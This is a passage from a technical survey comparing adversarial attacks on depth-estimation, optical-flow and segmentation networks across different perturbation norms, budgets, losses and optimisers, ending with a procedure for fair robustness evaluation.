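| L2 | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.62, 0.79) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Cap | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

An L2 attacker who wants to increase the average error puts most of the change into the second input, while one who wants to increase the worst pixel's error puts most of it into the first. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) draws the same distinction for networks that predict brain responses. The top singular vector of J gives the largest overall change in the responses, but changing a single response requires a different perturbation.

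The 2020 depth study by Wong and colleagues combined a cap with an average relative error. Under this combination, moving the prediction as far as possible from the original is one of the NP-hard cases, even for an exactly linear network. A target makes the problem easier. If the attacker wants the whole scene to look 10% farther away, every predicted depth has to rise, so the attacker can use the simple gradient formula until some pixels reach the target.

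Balda and colleagues start their untargeted attack from a random point near the clean image, because the squared difference from the network's own prediction has zero gradient at the clean image itself. Roth and colleagues prove that, where the network is linear and the steps are very large, PGD on the difference between clean and attacked outputs is equivalent to the power method, which multiplies repeatedly by the Jacobian J and its transpose Jᵀ to find the perturbation that J amplifies most. A single gradient step performs only one round of this multiplication, so taking more steps can strengthen an untargeted attack even on a linear network.

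*JIVE* (2026) measured how much a perturbation's effect can depend on its direction in image generators. The singular values fell rapidly, and random perturbations generally did not change the final image meaningfully. A perturbation's norm is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known.

### Why distant pixels matter

Each row of the Jacobian J shows which input values influence one output pixel. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses these derivatives to define an output's effective receptive field, the region of input pixels with a non-negligible influence on it. *Poppy* (2026) instead computes single columns of J to map how changing one input pixel affects the whole output of a network that predicts the direction each surface faces.

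Distant pixels can have a large combined effect under a per-value cap even if each has little influence. Suppose a predicted depth has a sensitivity of 1 to each of 1,000 nearby colour values and 0.01 to each of 300,000 distant ones. If each value can change by at most ε, changing only the nearby values moves the prediction by up to 1,000ε, and changing only the distant ones moves it by up to 3,000ε. With an L2 limit, the distant values have about a sixth of the effect of the nearby ones, and with an L1 limit they have a hundredth.

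*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* tested attacks of this kind by perturbing regions outside the objects whose labels were targeted. The attacks barely affected FCN, an early segmentation network that relies mostly on local information. They affected PSPNet, PSANet and DANet, which use more of the surrounding scene, much more strongly, even when the perturbed region covered less than 1% of the image. All four networks share the same type of backbone, so the difference is plausibly due to how they use context.

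The depth study partly removed objects from the predicted depth map by changing only pixels outside them, which fits the same explanation. The size of this effect should depend on the norm, but the study used only a cap.

### Scaling and adding depth perturbations

Wong and colleagues scaled and summed their perturbations, and the results give some evidence on whether depth networks respond linearly. As they increased their flip perturbation from zero to full strength, the predicted scene changed smoothly.

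A smooth change is weaker evidence than a linear one. Suppose the flip replaces a road surface 8 m away with a building 40 m away. If depth responded linearly, half the perturbation would give 24 m. The study's images show disparity, which is inversely proportional to depth. A linear response in disparity would give about 13 m, so the response can't be linear in both. Wong and colleagues show example images but don't measure individual pixels, and they describe portions of the scene as flipping, so some areas may have changed before others.

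When the perturbations for 10% closer and 10% farther were added together, they nearly cancelled in the input, and their sum had a much smaller norm than either one. Almost any network would return nearly its original prediction for such a small change, so that prediction is not evidence that two equal and opposite effects cancelled in the output.

The result still supports the linear account in another way. If the gradient stays roughly the same around an image, reversing the desired change in depth should reverse the best perturbation. The attack computed the two perturbations separately, and they were nearly opposite. They could easily have been different if the gradient had changed a lot.

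Wong and colleagues also added a perturbation made for Monodepth to one made for Monodepth2. When each was capped at 0.002, the sum fooled both networks almost as well as the separate perturbations did. It became less effective with larger caps. This is consistent with the networks responding less linearly at larger budgets, but each perturbation may also have pulled the other network's prediction away from the target.

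### Where the linear account fails

In a linear network, multiplying the cap by 2.5 would let an attacker move the prediction 2.5 times as far. Wong and colleagues found that their attack could scale predictions by at most about 15% with a cap of 0.002 and about 20% with a cap of 0.005. A linear response would give 37.5% at the larger cap. Either the network's response was already less than proportional at 0.005, or the attack used the larger budget less efficiently.

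Experiments on classifiers measure this more directly. Roth and colleagues compared the internal features of CIFAR-10 networks with the linear prediction as they increased the perturbation. Networks trained on adversarial examples stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation size used in training, while an ordinary network departed much more from the prediction. The largest singular value of the ordinary network's Jacobian also became large around the image, so the Jacobian at the clean image can understate the damage from a larger perturbation. At a cap of 0.005, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* still found that average gradient size closely tracked a classifier's vulnerability to PGD.

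When the gradient changes between the clean image and the attacked one, the closed-form perturbation is no longer the best. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that, for p of 2 or more, the best perturbation must satisfy the same formula with the gradient taken at the attacked image. The perturbation then appears on both sides of the equation, so an attacker has to search for it in steps.

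The colour range also limits an attack, because a white pixel can get darker but not brighter. If brightening the pixel would raise the error, a valid attack gains nothing from it. Reversing the target lets the same pixel contribute fully, so the best perturbations for the two targets are no longer exact opposites. In the depth study, the perturbations on white surfaces were probably faint because the gradients there were small or kept changing sign. The colour limit is a less likely cause, since the published algorithm let values go above 1.

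Some targets may be out of reach for any permitted perturbation. In the linear account, changing the output by Δ along a direction with singular value σ takes a perturbation with L2 norm Δ/σ, so a target that depends on weakly amplified directions can require a very large perturbation. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) makes the related point that, for networks that output whole physical fields, the perturbation that raises the current error fastest can be far from the one that J amplifies most.

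The upside-down street scenes that Wong and colleagues couldn't fully produce might be targets of this kind, which need larger perturbations, or the network might be unable to output them for any small change to the photograph. Measuring how strongly J amplifies perturbations towards these scenes would help to separate the two explanations.

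## Comparing attacks that are limited in different norms

Schmalfuss and colleagues define a strong attack on optical flow as one that finds the most destructive perturbation within a given bound. By this definition, two attacks are fully comparable if they share a target, a norm and a bound. The flow attacks available in 2022 did not meet this condition, because one capped the change to each colour value, another limited the area of a patch, and PCFA limited the L2 norm.

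### Distance to the target and distance from the original

Schmalfuss and colleagues measure an attack's strength by the average endpoint error (AEE) between the attacked flow and the target flow, and a network's robustness by the AEE between its attacked and unattacked flows. A low value means a strong attack on the first measure and a robust network on the second.

The robustness measure is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Computing this constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, but every attack gives a lower bound on it, equal to the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation.

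Neither measure uses the true flow. Using it would mix accuracy with robustness, and the true flow is unknown for a perturbed pair of frames. A patch is a partial exception, since it hides part of the scene and its own motion is known. The flow attack in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* uses the true flow where a dataset provides it and the network's unattacked prediction where it doesn't, so the attack's objective differs between datasets.

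The robustness measure has a weakness when the target is zero flow (no motion anywhere). A completely successful attack moves each predicted vector by exactly its own length, so a network that predicts fast motion can be moved further than one that predicts slow motion. RAFT, an accurate network that refines its prediction repeatedly, predicts an average motion of 32.37 pixels on the KITTI test images. For the other networks, we can roughly estimate the average motion by adding the distance moved and the distance left to zero flow, both published for perturbations that work on many frame pairs. For RAFT this sum is 32.1, close to the true value.

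| Network | Estimated average motion before the attack | Distance to zero flow after PCFA | Share of motion left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 16 | 4.54 | 28% |
| PWCNet | 22 | 4.28 | 19% |
| FlowNet2 | 24 | 3.22 | 14% |
| GMA | 31 | 3.59 | 12% |
| RAFT | 32 | 3.76 | 12% |

Schmalfuss and colleagues rank SpyNet as the most robust and least accurate of the five, and RAFT and GMA as accurate but fragile. The last column supports that order, with a smaller gap. The attack moves RAFT's prediction by roughly 29 pixels and SpyNet's by roughly 12, but it erases 88% of the original motion for RAFT and 72% for SpyNet.

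### How PCFA works

PCFA looks for perturbations of two frames that bring the predicted flow close to the target while keeping their joint L2 norm below a limit b, which grows with the image size. With AEE as the loss, it minimises

AEE(attacked flow, target flow) + μ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂² − b²).

The second term penalizes exceeding the limit, in proportion to the excess in the squared norm. The plain L2 norm has no derivative at zero, where the attack starts, and squaring avoids this problem. For two KITTI frames and a bound of ε₂ = 0.005, b² is about 70. With the weight μ at 500,000, exceeding b² by 0.0001 would add 50 to the loss. That is more than the 32.37 pixels that separate RAFT's unattacked flow from zero, so exceeding the limit by a meaningful amount would raise the loss overall.

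The perturbed colours also have to stay between 0 and 1. An attack can clip them after each step, or it can use a change of variables, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for classifiers. PCFA then optimises an unrestricted number w for each colour value x and computes the perturbation as

δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x.

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the new colour, x + δ, lies between 0 and 1 for any w. A colour value of 0.8 corresponds to w = 0.69, while w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. This version needs a separate perturbation for each frame, so PCFA uses clipping instead when both frames share one.

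For each frame pair, PCFA takes 20 steps with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses earlier gradients to estimate how the loss curves.

### One L2 limit, several losses

Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT with the same bound, ε₂ = 0.005, and three losses: AEE, the mean squared error, and the cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two flow vectors. These are the distances to a zero-flow target, in pixels:

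| Loss | Clipping | Change of variables |
|---|---|---|
| AEE | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| Mean squared error | 10.51 | 7.46 |
| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 32.37 |

The distance ranges from 3.54 to 32.37 under a single L2 limit, but the figure of 32.37 is the result of no attack at all. A zero vector has no direction, so the cosine loss gave the optimiser no usable gradient and the perturbation never left its starting values. Among the attacks that worked, the distance still varied by a factor of three, so the limit alone doesn't determine an attack's strength.

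The cosine loss also failed when the target was the reverse of the original flow. Without an attack, the distance to this target is twice the average motion, or about 65 pixels. PCFA reduced it to 18.84 pixels with the AEE loss, but the cosine loss increased it to 86.00 with the change of variables and 129.44 with clipping. With clipping, the flow also ended up 81.35 pixels from the original prediction, further than a perfect attack would have moved it. Judged only by how far it moved the flow, this failed attack would seem extremely effective.

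### PCFA against I-FGSM

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared PCFA with I-FGSM on five networks and at five budgets, using a zero-flow target and the AEE loss for both attacks. They gave I-FGSM a cap equal to PCFA's ε₂ and ran it for ten steps, each one tenth of the cap. They then plotted each attack's distance to the target against its realised L2 norm. PCFA came closer to the target on every network and at every perturbation size.

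The two attacks' points don't line up on the horizontal axis because I-FGSM rarely changes every colour value by the full cap. For example, if the gradient for a colour value is positive in eight steps and negative in two, that value ends up changed by only 60% of the cap.

An ideal L2 attack does at least as well as one that caps the change to each value and has the same L2 norm, so PCFA was bound to beat I-FGSM in this comparison if its optimiser worked well. The result shows that PCFA is better at finding the worst case at a given L2 norm. It doesn't show that PCFA would also do better if the attacks were compared by the largest change to any value, which is the quantity I-FGSM limits.

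The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because I-FGSM had ten steps and PCFA had 20, and an L-BFGS step can run the network more than once. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that stopping at the cap also weakens an attack, because the attack can't search for a better perturbation near the boundary. I-FGSM can continue after reaching the cap. Schrodi and colleagues, who first used it on flow, took steps of 0.002 with a cap of 0.02, which also reaches the cap in ten steps. For a target flow in the shape of the number 42, they continued to 100 steps and found that more steps brought the flow closer to its target.

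Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, measured the effect of extra steps more precisely. They attacked RAFT on KITTI with a cap of 8/255, steps of 0.01 and a zero-flow target. Their own attack, CosPGD, differs from PGD in how it weights the pixels. PGD adds up the losses of all pixels equally, and it can leave some regions almost untouched while it improves others. CosPGD gives less weight to pixels whose prediction is already similar to the target. These are the remaining distances to zero flow, in pixels:

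| Steps | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.7 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| CosPGD | 20.6 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

With these settings, a colour value that starts unchanged is almost at the cap after three steps. An attack that stopped there would leave nearly three times the distance that PGD leaves after 40 steps. The loss accounts for little of the remaining distance at first, but a third of it by the end.

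PCFA's result suggests that the 40-step PGD attack was poorly optimised too. PCFA came within 3.54 pixels of zero flow with a root-mean-square change of at most 1.3 grey levels, while PGD stayed 7.3 pixels away even though it could change every value by up to eight grey levels. The test images differ, and the trained weights may too, but this seems unlikely to explain why the attack with the much larger limit did worse. PGD's fixed steps of 2.5 grey levels may have been too large.

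When Agnihotri and colleagues gave CosPGD and PCFA the same L2 limit, targets, change of variables and number of steps, the two performed about equally on RAFT, PWCNet, GMA and SpyNet. Much of PCFA's lead over I-FGSM may therefore come from how long and how well each attack searched.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. At bounds of 0.01 and above, I-FGSM moved the flow about as far from the original prediction as PCFA did, but not as close to zero. The two attacks would look about equal at these bounds if judged by the robustness measure alone, partly because PCFA had already erased most of the motion and had little left to change.

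### A patch against a whole-image perturbation

The patch attack by Anurag Ranjan and colleagues pastes the same coloured disc into both frames, with a limit on the disc's area but none on its colours. Schmalfuss and colleagues compared a disc 102 pixels across with a PCFA perturbation added to both frames, and measured how far each moved the predicted flow from the original. Both attacks were universal, meaning that one perturbation had to work on many frame pairs.

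The third column of the table is an estimate of how much of the patch's effect comes from the pixels it covers. The disc hides about 1.75% of a KITTI frame and doesn't move between frames, so zero flow is the correct prediction there. If the hidden part of the scene had average motion, predicting zero under the patch would produce the change in that column, even if predictions elsewhere were no worse.

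| Network | Patch | Zero flow under the patch alone | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 3.29 |
| SpyNet | 1.38 | 0.29 | 2.25 |
| PWCNet | 1.37 | 0.38 | 2.99 |
| RAFT | 0.76 | 0.57 | 3.52 |
| GMA | 0.95 | 0.54 | 3.81 |

For RAFT, a correct response to the patch could account for three quarters of the measured change. This is the only case where leaving out the true flow is clearly a problem. Schrodi and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the true flow to zero under the patch before computing the error.

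Schmalfuss and colleagues say the two attacks perturb a similar amount of information per frame. Their supplement bases this on a guess that the patch's root-mean-square change was 0.40% to 3.97% of the colour range, while PCFA's limit was 0.50%. They assume the patch changes every value it covers by the same amount, which gives the smallest possible L2 norm for a given average change. The patch therefore probably had the larger L2 norm, and PCFA still moved the flow further. But PCFA could change every pixel in the frame, about 57 times as many as the patch, so a limit on the number of changed pixels would have ruled it out.

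Besides the norm, the attacks differed in placement, loss and target. The patch had to work at any position and at varying angles and sizes, and its training used the cosine loss to reverse the flow. PCFA had a fixed position, the AEE loss and a zero-flow target. The supplement lists Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, as the training data, while the main paper lists KITTI. The PCFA figures exactly match the paper's separate KITTI results, so KITTI is evidently correct for them.

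The patch also seems to be weaker than a patch can be against FlowNet2. Schrodi and colleagues optimised a patch of the same size against FlowNet2, and at the worst position it raised the error against the true flow from 10.07 to 12.40 pixels. Their hand-drawn disc of black and white stripes raised it to 21.63. Ranjan's group had also prepared FlowNet2's input with the wrong colour scaling, which may have further weakened the patch in the PCFA comparison.

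Position matters just as much, and no norm measures it. With FlowNetC, the most vulnerable network tested, the striped disc gave an error of 23.41 pixels at a typical position and 46.12 at the worst one.

Requiring one perturbation to work on many frames weakens an attack far more than most of these differences do. At the same L2 limit, a PCFA perturbation made for a single frame pair brought RAFT's output within 3.76 pixels of zero flow, but a universal one left it 28.5 pixels away. Schrodi and colleagues likewise found that small universal perturbations under a cap did little harm to flow networks. Comparing a universal patch with a whole-image perturbation made for each frame pair would therefore have revealed very little about norms.

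### Training under one limit and testing under another

A network trained to resist one kind of perturbation may still be vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* tested this on Monodepth2. One version was trained on perturbations that could change up to a tenth of an object's pixels by any amount (an L0 limit), and another on perturbations that could change each colour value by at most 0.1. Both used the same self-supervised method, which needs no measured depths because it uses the predicted depth to reconstruct one camera view from another and penalises differences from the real view.

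The aim of the attacks was then to make the object look farther away. Each error below is the average difference, in metres, between the depths the same network predicts with and without the perturbation.

| Attack | Original network | L0-trained | Cap-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 1/10 of pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| L0, 1/3 of pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 |
| Cap of 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
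| Cap of 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Cap of 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| Patch on 1/10 of the object | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

L0 training protected the network against capped attacks almost as well as training with a cap did, and slightly better at the largest cap. Training with a cap protected less well against L0 attacks. When an attack could change a third of the pixels, the cap-trained network had eight times the error of the L0-trained one. DepthHints, a second depth network, showed a similar pattern, with errors of 0.48 m after L0 training and 1.45 m after cap training for the same attack.

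The training budgets weren't equal, so the comparison doesn't establish that L0 training is generally better. Changing a tenth of the pixels from one extreme to the other gives a root-mean-square change of 0.32 over the object, while a cap of 0.1 limits it to 0.1. The L0-trained network may have learned to resist capped attacks partly because it trained on larger perturbations.

The training method matters too. The same L0 perturbations gave poor results with contrastive training, which teaches a network to produce similar internal features for clean and perturbed images. This training raised Monodepth2's error from 11.68 m to 12.74 m against a cap of 0.1, and from 2.71 m to 6.40 m against the patch. These results contradict the paper's statement that all the trained networks resist every attack better than the originals.

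*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, added attacks with other limits. An attack with an L2 limit of 24 caused an error of 13.02 m on the original Monodepth2 and 0.93 m on the L0-trained one. A black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, caused an error of 0.92 m on the original network after 5,000 queries and 0.42 m on the trained one.

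They also ran APGD, the adaptive form of PGD. At a cap of 0.1, it caused an error of 0.93 m on the L0-trained network, compared with 1.53 m for ordinary PGD. Researchers usually consider APGD the stronger attack, so a study that used it alone would have overstated the protection. The PGD attacks had only ten steps, and the flow results above suggest that longer attacks could cause larger errors. The protection is probably real, since the errors fell substantially under many kinds of limit, but its size is uncertain.

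### Attacks that use light

Cheng and colleagues also tried AdvLight, an attack that imitates a beam of light. L0 training reduced its effect only slightly, from 0.51 m to 0.49 m, but the attack had done little damage to begin with. Attacks that use real light can do more damage, and no image norm describes their budget.

Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected coloured patterns onto objects in a one-twelfth scale model of a room. Their attack projects a pattern, photographs the scene, runs the depth network and compares its prediction with the depths of the same scene without the object. An evolutionary algorithm then uses the best patterns to generate new ones. Against Depth Anything v2, the attack ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns each, or about 54,000 photographs.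 The final pattern reduced the object's presence in the depth map to 0.31, on a scale where 1 means fully present and 0 means gone.

The perturbation here is the projected light, which can brighten a surface but not darken it. A researcher could photograph the scene with and without the pattern and compute the norm of the difference. That norm would vary with the room lighting, the object's colour and the camera's exposure, even if the pattern stayed the same. The number of photographs is a better measure of the attacker's effort.

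In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attached nine infrared lamps to a moving object. Their perturbation consists of nine brightness values between 0 and 1, and the lamps have to change from one video frame to the next. They compared their attack only with unattacked scenes, because they found no other method with the same physical set-up. Their invisibility score is 1 when the predicted flow is completely blank. On RAFT with 12 refinement rounds, the score was 0.82 without an attack and 0.92 with it.

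### A procedure for fair comparison

For attacks that do change pixel values, a fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. **Use the same images, network and target, and report the result of no attack.** A distance of 7 pixels to zero flow is impressive if the network originally predicted 32 and poor if it predicted 10. The attacks should also be of the same type, either made for each image or universal.

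2. **Use the same loss and the same amount of computation.** Researchers should count every run of the network, including those inside an optimiser's step and those used for tuning. Agnihotri and colleagues give an example of why this matters. They attacked an adversarially trained segmentation network with CosPGD and SegPGD, which weights pixels by whether their labels are already wrong. After 10 steps, CosPGD left the lower mean intersection-over-union at all four caps. After 300 steps, SegPGD did so at three of the four. If a new loss is the thing being tested, only the loss should differ.

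3. **Enforce each limit during the optimisation, and keep searching after the perturbation reaches it.** Otherwise the result understates what an attacker could do within the limit.

4. **Try more than one attack under each limit.** *DispBench* makes this easier for stereo networks by offering PGD, APGD, CosPGD and others in one tool. Researchers can also check whether a looser limit ever gives a worse result. In the PCFA experiments on PWCNet, separate perturbations for the two frames came within 4.28 pixels of the target, while a single shared one came within 3.82. Separate perturbations could have been identical, so an ideal attack would have done at least as well with them. The search must have missed something.

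5. **Report every realised norm of the finished perturbation.** This means the mean absolute change, the root-mean-square change, the largest change and the number of changed pixels, whichever of them the attack limited. If one attack does more damage and is no larger in any of these norms, it is stronger by all of them. If it is smaller in some and larger in others, as with PCFA and the patch, the result holds only for the norms in which it is no larger.

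6. **Plot the error over a range of budgets, once for each norm.** To compare a capped attack with an L2 attack, researchers could run the capped one first, measure its L2 norm on each image and give the L2 attack exactly that limit. They could then run the L2 attack again with the cap added. The difference between its two results would estimate how much the cap costs the attacker, and the remaining gap to the capped attack would come from the loss and the search.

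## Fixing the damage and minimising the perturbation in segmentation

Minimum-norm attacks fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. They suit segmentation better than depth or flow because each pixel's label is either right or wrong. A condition such as "at least 90% of labels wrong" is therefore clear, and the smallest perturbation norm that meets it is a single number for each image.

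### A condition for every pixel

Rony and colleagues start from the strictest version of the problem, in which the attack has to change every label. If yᵢ is the correct class of pixel i, the attacker has to minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to two conditions:

- the network's highest-scoring class at pixel i differs from yᵢ, for every i;
- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, so the attacker can search for a single weight that balances this requirement against the perturbation norm. In segmentation, a single weight would make the attack put as much effort into pixels whose labels have already changed as into pixels that are still labelled correctly, so each pixel needs its own weight.

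In practice, researchers don't insist on every pixel. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, replace the first condition with

pixel error(x + δ) ≥ μ,

where μ is any share of the pixels. Rony and colleagues admit that their choice of 99% is arbitrary. It is also demanding. An attack that erases every pedestrian from a street scene may change less than 1% of the labels, and by this standard it would fail. An untargeted attack that does succeed can produce a segmentation so unrealistic that, as Rony and colleagues note, a filter could easily reject it. They therefore ran targeted attacks as well. On Pascal VOC the target was an image with nothing but background, and on Cityscapes it was a smoothed map of the most common label at each position.

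### How ALMAProx works

Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMAProx, repeats these steps 500 times:

1. **Measure how close each pixel is to flipping.** The attack takes the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class, and divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 8, 6 and 4 and the first class is correct, the result is (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 0.5. It becomes negative once the label is wrong.
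2. **Ignore the most stubborn pixels.** The attack ignores none at first and 1% by the end. Otherwise the weights on pixels that won't flip would keep growing, which could enlarge the perturbation.
3. **Turn each result into a penalty with its own weight.** A pixel's weight can rise while its label is right and fall once the label is wrong. A scale factor shared by all pixels also rises by about 2% when fewer than 99% of labels are wrong, and falls by about 2% otherwise.
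4. **Take a gradient step** that lowers the sum of the penalties.
5. **Shrink the perturbation** with what optimisation researchers call a proximal step.

The last step replaces the perturbation δ with the valid perturbation p that minimises

½‖p − δ‖₂² + λ‖p‖∞.

The first term keeps p close to δ, and the second penalises a high peak. The solution is to clip δ at a new cap, which in this simple form is set so that the clipped-off amounts add up to λ. For changes of 0.010, 0.006 and 0.002, with λ = 0.006, the new cap is 0.005, because clipping removes 0.005 from the first change and 0.001 from the second. ALMAProx uses a weighted version that penalises clipping more at colour values with large recent gradients.

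PGD always clips at the same cap, while ALMAProx adjusts its cap during the attack. The penalties raise the cap and the proximal step lowers it.

### Median norms

For comparison, Rony and colleagues adapted several classification attacks. They ran I-FGSM and PGD inside a 13-step binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible caps to find the smallest that works. Two other attacks, FMN and PDPGD, already minimise the norm. The table gives the median L-infinity norm for untargeted attacks, in grey levels. A failed attack counts as 255, so a median of 255 means the attack failed on at least half the images. The DAG figures are for the smaller of two step sizes.

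| Attack | Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ | Pascal VOC, HRNet | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 146.32 | 227.11 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 80.10 | 152.08 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, score-ratio loss | 7.22 | 11.11 | 17.75 | 84.22 |
| DAG | 5.23 | 8.49 | 5.95 | 8.59 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.97 | 1.08 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| ALMAProx | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

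DAG's median perturbations are 16 to 26 times as large as ALMAProx's, so testing these networks only with DAG would make them seem far more robust than they are. Anurag Arnab and colleagues similarly overestimated robustness in 2018, when they reported mIoUs of around 50% with changes capped at one grey level. ALMAProx reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes to 2.1% with no change larger than 0.55 grey levels.

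An attack can have a low median perturbation and still fail on many images. FMN's median for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes is under two grey levels, but its average is 96.57 because the attack failed on about 35% of the images. The average for ALMAProx is 0.26, almost the same as its median.

Targeted attacks were harder than untargeted ones on Cityscapes, with ALMAProx medians of 1.15 grey levels for DeepLabV3+ and 0.65 for SegFormer. They were easier on Pascal VOC, presumably because most pixels are background and so already match the target.

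Most of these perturbations are too small to survive rounding to 8 bits, and Rony and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attack. The norms are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what an attacker could do with an image file.

### Weighting the pixels that are already wrong

The two PGD rows in the table differ only in their loss, but on Pascal VOC the median with cross-entropy is more than ten times as large. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training segmentation networks, has no upper limit, so PGD can keep raising it at pixels whose labels are already wrong without flipping any more labels.

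SegPGD and CosPGD deal with this by weighting the pixels. SegPGD, which Jindong Gu and colleagues published in 2022, maximises

(1 − λ) · (loss over correct pixels) + λ · (loss over wrong pixels).

The weight λ starts low and rises to about ½, where SegPGD becomes the same as PGD. It has to rise because an attack that concentrates only on the correct pixels loses strength as they become fewer. CosPGD, by Agnihotri and colleagues, instead multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer. For a pixel with three possible classes, the weights are:

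| Predicted probabilities (correct class first) | PGD | SegPGD at λ = 0.25 | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The prediction hardly changes between the second and third rows, but SegPGD's weight falls by two thirds. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that such jumps make the gradient fluctuate. They found that its direction changed less often over 100 steps with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD. DAG has the sharpest jump, because it drops a pixel from its loss as soon as the predicted label is wrong.

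With an L-infinity cap of 8/255 and 100 steps, PGD reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. At a cap of 2/255, the three attacks reduced SegFormer's mIoU on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, to 3.30%, 2.19% and 1.37% respectively. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD also beat the other two under L2 limits, at all the commonly used budgets and step sizes, and that its lead grew with the number of steps.

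The order did change on the adversarially trained network where SegPGD overtook CosPGD at most caps after 300 steps. Francesco Croce and colleagues had trained that network with a cap of 4/255. These are the full results, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Cap | mIoU, CosPGD | mIoU, SegPGD | Pixel accuracy, CosPGD | Pixel accuracy, SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.05% | 63.80% | 88.48% | 88.41% |
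| 8/255 | 39.52% | 38.69% | 72.81% | 72.90% |
| 12/255 | 12.66% | 11.27% | 34.63% | 35.85% |
| 16/255 | 2.90% | 3.36% | 8.78% | 12.17% |

mIoU and pixel accuracy agree on which attack is stronger at 4/255 and 16/255. At the two caps in between, SegPGD lowers mIoU more, while CosPGD lowers pixel accuracy more. This may be because SegPGD does more of its damage to classes that cover few pixels, which count as much as large classes in mIoU. At 4/255 and 8/255 the attacks differ by less than one percentage point, so their order could easily change on another network.

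### Hardened networks that failed below one grey level

Adversarial training is meant to increase the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a model, and minimum-norm attacks can test whether it does. Halmosi and Jelasity tested a PSPNet that Xiaogang Xu and colleagues had trained with DDC-AT, a method in which half of each training batch is adversarial and half is clean. They compared it with PGD-AT-100, a PSPNet they had trained only on adversarial images.

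Against six steps of PGD with a cap of 0.03, DDC-AT looked like a better defence than PGD-AT-100, with an mIoU of 28.70% compared with 19.01%. Halmosi and Jelasity then kept the same cap, ran several attacks for 120 steps and took the lowest score for each image. DDC-AT fell to 0.51% and PGD-AT-100 to 10.13%. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on half-adversarial batches had mostly made the network's gradients less useful to certain attacks, without fixing the underlying weakness.

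*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) extended the test to 22 hardened networks and ten attacks. Four of the attacks, including ALMAProx, look for a perturbation that makes nearly every label wrong, and the other six maximise damage under a cap of 8/255.

Under minimum-norm attacks, ordinary networks resisted perturbations of up to about a quarter of a grey level, and networks hardened with half-adversarial batches, including DDC-AT, resisted up to about half. Halmosi and colleagues regard this difference as practically insignificant because an 8-bit image can't store either change. Other hardened networks kept some robustness up to about 16 grey levels (16/255).

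Training only on adversarial images seems to account for most of the difference, but it can reduce accuracy on unattacked images. On Pascal VOC, it lowered DeepLabV3's pixel accuracy on these images from about 92% to 80%. The networks from Croce's group were also trained only on adversarial images but lost less than one point. They had a newer architecture and started from an already robust backbone.

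ALMAProx was clearly the best attack where small perturbations were enough, but other attacks did better where large ones were needed. The tests at 8/255 show the same pattern. The table gives the pixel accuracy of DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. The last column uses the most damaging of the ten attacks on each image.

| Training | No attack | ALMAProx | Best attack per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 92.78% | 0.87% | 0.04% |
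| PGD, all-adversarial batches | 84.69% | 82.38% | 48.38% |

The 82.38% in the second row is partly a result of the procedure, because ALMAProx searched for a perturbation of any size and Halmosi and colleagues then shrank it to fit the cap. Shirian and colleagues saw the same effect when they clipped finished perturbations in tests on classifiers. Even so, the best single attack on this network left 50.45% of pixels correct, two points more than choosing the strongest attack for each image, so no single attack worked best on every image.

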